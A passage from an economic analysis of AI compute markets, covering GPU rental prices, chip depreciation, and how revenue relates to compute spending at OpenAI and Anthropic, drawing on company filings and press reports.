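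AI developers that rent GPUs with borrowed or invested money face a similar limit. Like the buyer in the earlier example who could raise only $400,000, they may have profitable uses for more GPUs but be unable to pay for them. In that case, rents can fall even while the marginal value of compute is high.

财联社 also listed delays in building data centres among the causes. These delays explain unsold servers, since a company can't use a server without a building and power for it. But they don't explain falling rents, because GPUs already running should become more valuable when others can't be switched on.

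Another explanation, from Ramp's co-chief executive Eric Glyman, is that much of the work companies give to AI doesn't need a smarter model. The token spending Ramp tracks jumped 42% in July but grew only 1.5% in August and September combined and 1.65% in October. In his view, the Jevons paradox had failed over the previous two months, because use was no longer growing fast enough to offset falling token prices.

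The timing fits this explanation poorly, because B200 rents peaked in early November, after three months of almost no growth in spending, and then fell just as spending recovered. In the week to November 15, Ramp's customers spent 12% more than a month earlier and used 27% more tokens. These figures cover only one week, though, and weak spending might affect contracts with a delay. Ramp's customers also account for only part of the demand for GPUs.

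More direct evidence that some companies had rented too much came in early December. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out spare servers. Drawing on the same reporting, Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, added that one well-known start-up with revenue of tens of millions of dollars a month was reselling capacity, and that such servers often sat idle between training runs.

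According to Conrad, a company like that should always have a use for another GPU. Its decision to resell implies that the hour was worth more to someone else, but the start-up could still have had a use for it. A developer that could earn $3 from an hour of its own experiments would make more by subletting the GPU for $5. It would be much stronger evidence of saturation if developers sublet at any price they could get, or left GPUs idle when nobody wanted them.

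Several companies that profit from building data centres rejected the idea of a glut. Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, expected demand to exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said demand was growing faster than the industry could build. But a senior trader at Goldman Sachs thought oversupply was now the biggest medium-term risk.

SemiAnalysis took a middle position. It had assumed in its model that Nvidia's high-end GB300 systems would rent for about $12 an hour, and SpaceX's new prices were still within that range. It therefore expected new Blackwell projects to earn a good return and did not expect SpaceX to slow its expansion in 2027.

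### How fast GPUs lose value

The fall in rental prices revived a dispute over how to account for GPUs, whose cost a company spreads over the years it expects to use them. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in 2023, which is an expense of $5,000 a year over six years or $10,000 a year over three. A company with a million H100s that chose six years instead of three would report $5 billion more profit in each of the first three years and $5 billion less in each of the next three.

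Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argues that the big technology companies assume their servers will last too long (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*). Microsoft and Alphabet have extended the assumed lives of some servers to between four and six years, while Nvidia releases new chips every 12 to 18 months. Burry called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimates that these companies could understate their costs by a total of $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

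In December 2025, Princeton CITP argued that the 70% fall in rents suggested demand for old GPUs was not strong enough to justify their cost. It reasoned that renting an old GPU is close to buying one second-hand, so strong demand would have kept rents high. But within three months, rents on one-year H100 contracts had risen by more than a third, and SemiAnalysis reported that some customers were renewing contracts at the rent they had agreed two or three years before.

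At the survey midpoints, an owner who bought an H100 in October 2023 and rented it out on three successive one-year contracts would have received roughly $26,000, $17,500 and $14,900. The total of about $58,000 is almost twice the price of the chip, but it also has to cover the rest of the server, networking, electricity, the building and interest. At March 2026 rents, a fourth year would bring in $20,600, more than the second or the third.

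Carmen Li of Silicon Data also said that older GPUs were holding their value better than expected, and that rents for some had risen. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in August 2026 that the company's chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". She expected supply to remain short until at least the end of Nvidia's 2028 financial year. Kress had a commercial interest in saying this, because Nvidia sells more chips if customers believe the chips last, but the rise in H100 rents supports her account.

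As Duprey points out, none of this settles the accounting question. Burry claims that companies spread the cost of GPUs over too many years, not that old GPUs become worthless. High rents in a chip's third or fourth year are weak evidence of what it will earn in its sixth, especially if Rubin ends the shortage that is keeping older chips in demand. Burry responded to The Information's figures by predicting that the fall had only started.

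An old chip's rent also depends on the rent of newer ones. In early September, the H100 rented for about half as much as the B200. If that ratio holds and the B200 drops back to $5, the H100 will rent for about $2.40. But the ratio may also fall, because new software may run poorly on old chips. Silicon Data found that B200 rents rose much more than H100 and A100 rents between May and November.

On Ornn's index, the H200's rent rose from 68% to 72% of the B200's between early September and late November, so by this measure the older chip did not lose value relative to the newer one. Tunguz treated the growing gap between the two rents as a sign of depreciation. The gap did widen in dollars, from $2.19 to $2.54, but both rents rose over the same period.

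Burry could be right about depreciation even if Conrad is right about returns to compute. A developer that can always use more compute will still prefer the cheapest source. If Rubin supplies the same compute for a third of the cost, H100 owners have to lower their rents to compete, however much compute developers want in total. They can keep renting out their H100s as long as the rent covers electricity and upkeep, but they may never recover the purchase price.

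## Company accounts: whether added compute brings added revenue

Conrad's fourth claim was that better or faster output brings in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest buyers of compute, sell that output. In 2026, the companies released some of their figures and the press reported others. Revenue and compute have grown together at each company, but it is much harder to tell how much of the revenue came from the added compute.

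### OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt

In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief reported the company's computing capacity alongside its revenue in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). She measured capacity in gigawatts (GW) of electric power and gave revenue at an annualised rate, roughly a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. The last column of the table shows the ratio of the two.

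| Year | Capacity | Annualised revenue | Revenue per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

OpenAI's capacity grew more than ninefold with no drop in revenue per gigawatt. Friar concluded that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that OpenAI would have won customers faster with more compute.

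Gigawatts understate the growth in compute because newer chips do more calculation per watt. OpenAI's compute, which Epoch AI estimates in H100-equivalents, grew 4.4-fold between 2024 and 2025, while its annualised revenue grew only about 3.3-fold. Revenue per H100-equivalent therefore fell by about a quarter, from roughly $15,500 to $11,800 a year. The estimates may refer to slightly different dates, but they suggest diminishing returns that a chart in gigawatts would not show.

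When a company's sales are rising quickly, its annualised rate is also higher than the revenue it earned over the year. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, citing audited accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron. That is $6.9 billion per gigawatt.

OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached roughly $50 billion by the end of September 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI would have needed about 4.8 GW of computing capacity to keep its 2025 ratio of revenue to capacity. If its capacity had tripled again, to 5.7 GW, revenue per gigawatt would have dropped to $8.8 billion.

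Two months later the annualised figure was still about $50 billion, and OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Any GPUs that OpenAI added in October and November had not yet increased its sales. Friar had allowed for this in January, when she wrote that "at times, capacity leads usage." Her statement is reasonable for a growing business, but it contradicts the literal claim that every additional GPU brings in revenue.

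### Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute

When it announced new chip orders in April, Anthropic (2026) put its annualised revenue at over $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The prospectus it published in October, before selling shares to the public, also includes spending on compute, which allows a closer comparison with revenue. The table combines figures that Parekh took from the prospectus with those in Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, and in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Some entries are calculated from totals and growth rates.

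| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $0.40 |
| Second, 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.57 |
| Fourth, 2025 | about $2.1 billion | about $3.0 billion | $0.67–0.69 |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $1.40 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |

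Over the last two quarters in the table, Anthropic's spending on compute rose by about 85% and its revenue rose more than fivefold. If revenue had grown only as fast as that spending, it would have reached about $3.8 billion instead of $11.6 billion, so most of the growth came from earning more per dollar of compute. Anthropic may have had better models, busier machines, or a larger share of its chips serving customers instead of training models. The totals don't separate these causes, and only some of them relate to returns to added GPUs.

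The April order also shows that revenue can grow before compute is added. It gave Anthropic access to about 3.5 GW of Google's TPUs from 2027, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026). Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, described the order as a way to keep pace with growth. Revenue had more than tripled by then, and the new chips were at least nine months away.

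### Why the two rise together

Friar described a loop in which compute improves the models, better models bring in customers, and their payments fund more compute. Revenue and compute will rise together in such a loop even if added compute improves the models only slightly. Suppose a company always spends half its revenue on compute, and a competitor's failure doubles its sales. Its compute soon doubles too, and a chart of the two looks just like Friar's, even though added chips did not cause the added sales.

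Better model quality can also increase both revenue and compute. A developer that finds a better training method attracts customers, and investors will then lend it money for more GPUs.

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's quarterly growth rose from 18% to almost 50%, on revenue of $10 billion. Anthropic's fell from 144% to 47%, on revenue of $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Bloomberg, as cited by Dina, attributed OpenAI's recovery to new models, steep price cuts and a push into agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed Anthropic's slowdown largely to customers' dislike of several recent Claude models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Neither explanation depends on who had more GPUs, though compute presumably helped make the better models.

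Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue rose by about $8.7 billion from the second quarter to the third, compared with about $7.8 billion the quarter before, so they were not simply taking customers from each other. The sum is approximate because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

### What happened when chips ran short

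A better test is a company that had willing customers but too few chips, and then got more. In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was out of GPUs and would at first offer GPT-4.5 only to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. Tens of thousands of GPUs were to arrive the following week, and OpenAI then extended the model to its $20 subscribers. They paid nothing extra for it, so the added chips could raise revenue only by attracting or keeping subscribers. The added chips did little for GPT-4.5 itself. In April, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for software developers, because the cheaper GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks.

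Anthropic's shortage in 2026 is more favourable to Conrad. Demand was so strong in the spring that the company capped the tokens customers could use in Claude Code, its programming tool, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic inks deal with Google, Broadcom for TPU capacity* (2026). From May it signed a series of deals for SpaceX's GPUs, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Revenue in the second quarter was $6.8 billion higher than in the first, while compute cost about $2.2 billion more. If the caps were turning away paying customers, some of the added revenue must have come from the added chips. But sales were already growing rapidly before May, so we can't tell from the timing how much of it did.

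Anthropic also pays more to get compute sooner. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term supply. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus, which names this spending as a main cause of the quarter's operating loss. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company buys such compute when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. Since Anthropic did not wait for cheaper supply, it evidently expected the last chips it rented to be worth more than the long-term price, although it may have valued them partly for keeping customers away from OpenAI.

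The results were much less impressive than the second quarter's $2.08 per dollar of compute. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and a charge for matching employees' donations, fell from 19% to 15%. Because revenue rose by $5.4 billion, adjusted profit still rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, but costs rose by roughly 94 cents for each added dollar of revenue.

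The same calculation for OpenAI gives a loss. Between the two quarters, its revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Its costs therefore rose by about $4.1 billion, or $1.24 per added dollar of revenue. Conrad's claim is about the return on the next unit, and these ratios come closer to measuring that than an average does. But the costs include salaries and research, and some of the spending is for models that customers will not pay for until later.

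### Serving customers, training and research

Only the GPUs that serve customers bring in revenue directly. Training and experiments pay off later, if the resulting model sells. Gross margin leaves out the cost of training and experiments, so it can be well above zero while the company loses money.

Suppose an AI company sells $10 billion of tokens a year and spends $4 billion on GPUs to produce them, for a gross margin of 60%. If it also spends $6 billion on training and research and $2 billion on other staff and marketing, it loses $2 billion. If its sales doubled at the same gross margin and its other costs stayed the same, it would make a $4 billion profit. If the other costs doubled too, it would lose $4 billion.

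In 2025, OpenAI seems to have used about as much compute for inference as for research and development, for which Epoch AI projected a cost of $9 billion. If inference cost the same, the company's revenue of $13.07 billion exceeded that cost by about $4 billion. This estimate is rough because it ignores other direct costs, and much of the inference was for people who use ChatGPT free. OpenAI's total costs were $34 billion, and it made an operating loss of $20.9 billion.

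Competition may prevent a lab from holding its research spending constant while sales grow, which is a problem for Conrad's claim. If so, a GPU used for research mainly preserves revenue that the lab already has. The lab still has a reason to buy the GPU, but its sales need not rise as a result.

The split between training and serving also affects how to read Anthropic's $2.08. If the company moves a tenth of its chips from training to serving waiting customers, revenue per dollar of compute rises immediately, but the company may have a weaker model a year later.

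### Orders that cloud companies have yet to fill

Cloud companies cite their unfilled orders as evidence that demand exceeds supply. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that it had $625 billion of commercial contracts still to deliver, about 45% of them from OpenAI. Amazon and Alphabet each reported a cloud backlog of about $240 billion at the end of 2025. On Microsoft's January call, finance chief Amy Hood said Azure revenue would have grown by more than 40%, rather than 39%, if Azure customers had received all the GPUs installed in the previous two quarters. Microsoft had kept some for its own AI products and research.

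Hood's estimate comes close to testing Conrad's claim, because it concerns what added GPUs would have earned. It implies that at least some of Azure's customers were ready to pay for more capacity. But all these companies have a reason to make such statements, since their shareholders worry that they are building too many data centres.

A backlog also doesn't measure current demand for chips, because it includes services due years from now and, in Microsoft's case, ordinary software. OpenAI accounted for about $280 billion of Microsoft's backlog at a time when OpenAI's annualised revenue was a little over $20 billion. Microsoft will collect most of that money only if OpenAI keeps growing or keeps finding investors.

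Anthropic has now committed even more, about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, Rijo reports. That includes about $121 billion to Google's cloud business. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also invest in Anthropic and buy access to its models, so part of the money circulates among the same few companies. The cloud companies' backlogs and the AI labs' commitments largely record the same contracts, so counting both as evidence of demand would be double counting. Both figures reflect what the labs expect to sell.

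If those expectations are wrong, the labs can't easily cut back. Tully found that 70% of a $630 billion group of Anthropic's contracts, by value, cannot be cancelled. Anthropic's customers are far less locked in, a mismatch that Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A payroll firm that overestimates its traffic can return its rented CPUs within the hour, but Anthropic would have to keep paying for most of its idle GPUs or find someone to take them over.

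### Cahn's $600 billion question

In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), the investor David Cahn estimated how much revenue would be needed to pay for one year's spending on GPUs. He started with the $150 billion a year that Nvidia was expected to be earning from data-centre chips by the end of 2024. He doubled it because chips are only about half the cost of a data centre, and doubled it again because the companies that use the data centres need a gross margin of about 50%. That made $600 billion, and even on generous assumptions he could find only about $100 billion of revenue.

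A rough update makes the gap larger. JPMorgan expected 16.3 million AI chips to ship in 2026. At an assumed average price of $20,000, they would cost $326 billion, and by Cahn's method, they would need to generate $1.3 trillion of revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $118 billion in the autumn, counting Anthropic's as four times its third-quarter revenue.

However, the chips have their whole working lives to earn the $1.3 trillion. Spread over five years, that is about $260 billion a year, though chips bought in other years must pay for themselves too. Companies other than the two labs also earn revenue from GPUs. Meta, for instance, uses them to choose which advertisements people see, and the return appears in its advertising revenue.

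Applied to Anthropic alone, Cahn's 50% margin means $2 of revenue for each dollar of compute, a ratio the company passed in the second quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors put Anthropic's firm long-term compute commitments at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027, which would require $92 billion of revenue. That is about 35% above Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, and the company grew by more than that in the third quarter alone. If it also kept SpaceX's GPUs all year at $3.1 billion a month, it would need about $166 billion, nearly two and a half times its third-quarter rate.

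Whether Anthropic can get there depends on why its growth slowed. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, raised the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is nearing saturation. OpenAI rebounded in the same quarter, so customers in general had probably not stopped wanting more AI by then. But OpenAI's sales were flat in October and November, which reopens the question, because customers may have stopped increasing their spending or gone back to Anthropic.

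### Whether a lead in compute lasts

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) raises a different objection, about who profits from scale. It argues that diminishing returns will bring models with small compute budgets close to the best ones, so that even a company that increases its compute much faster than its competitors will eventually have little advantage in capability.

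Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a developer with 100 times Chinchilla's compute reaches a loss 0.088 lower than a rival with Chinchilla's compute. If both then increase their compute a hundredfold, the ratio between them stays the same, but the gap in loss shrinks to 0.039. Even with unlimited compute, the leader could get no more than 0.069 below the rival's new loss. If customers pay a premium for the difference between models, that premium should shrink too, and the last GPU the leader adds may bring in very little revenue even though it still lowers the loss.

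Their argument depends on developers continuing to train models to predict the same kind of text. It applies less clearly to reinforcement learning, or to agents that use more compute to finish longer tasks. A small difference in loss can be worth a lot if it lets an agent complete a week's work without a fatal mistake. A competitor's cheaper model also needs GPUs to serve its users, so the leader's profits could disappear while the industry's demand for chips kept growing.

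Prices are showing early signs of pressure. Nolan reports that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have risen by $6.0 billion instead of $5.4 billion, so growth in use still far outweighed the discounts. OpenAI cut prices more aggressively in the same quarter and its revenue rose by half, though it had also released better models.

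### Idle GPUs and capped budgets

Many companies that use GPUs do not use them fully. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) measured one of Microsoft's internal clusters in late 2017. GPUs assigned to a job were busy only about 52% of the time on average, partly because they had to wait for data from other machines. The measurements are old, but Microsoft had skilled engineers, so an ordinary firm might do worse. Such a firm could get more work from its existing GPUs before buying another, as could the AI start-ups that were quietly subletting spare servers in December 2026. But a firm whose GPUs sit idle waiting for data may still have more work for them to do.

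Capped budgets are a bigger problem for the claim that added compute brings added revenue. When Anthropic limited Claude Code in the spring, it was short of GPUs, and more of them could bring in more money. But when a customer gives each of its programmers a fixed monthly allowance for AI, spending is limited by that budget. Suppose the AI industry's customers have $100 billion to spend in total, and the industry doubles its GPUs. It can sell twice as many tokens only at half the price, so its revenue is still $100 billion.

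Conrad's fifth claim was that AI developers buy on a fixed budget. If their customers also do, that undermines the fourth claim. In that case, one developer could still gain revenue by adding GPUs, but only by taking it from other developers.

The budgets of Anthropic's customers have grown quickly so far. By September 2026, customers who had already been buying a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, and the number of customers worth over $100,000 a year had risen from 950 to more than 11,900. The ninefold figure is weighted by spending, so a few very large accounts can dominate it, and about 250 customers were each spending over $10 million. Many customers were presumably moving from trials to regular use, which each can do only once.
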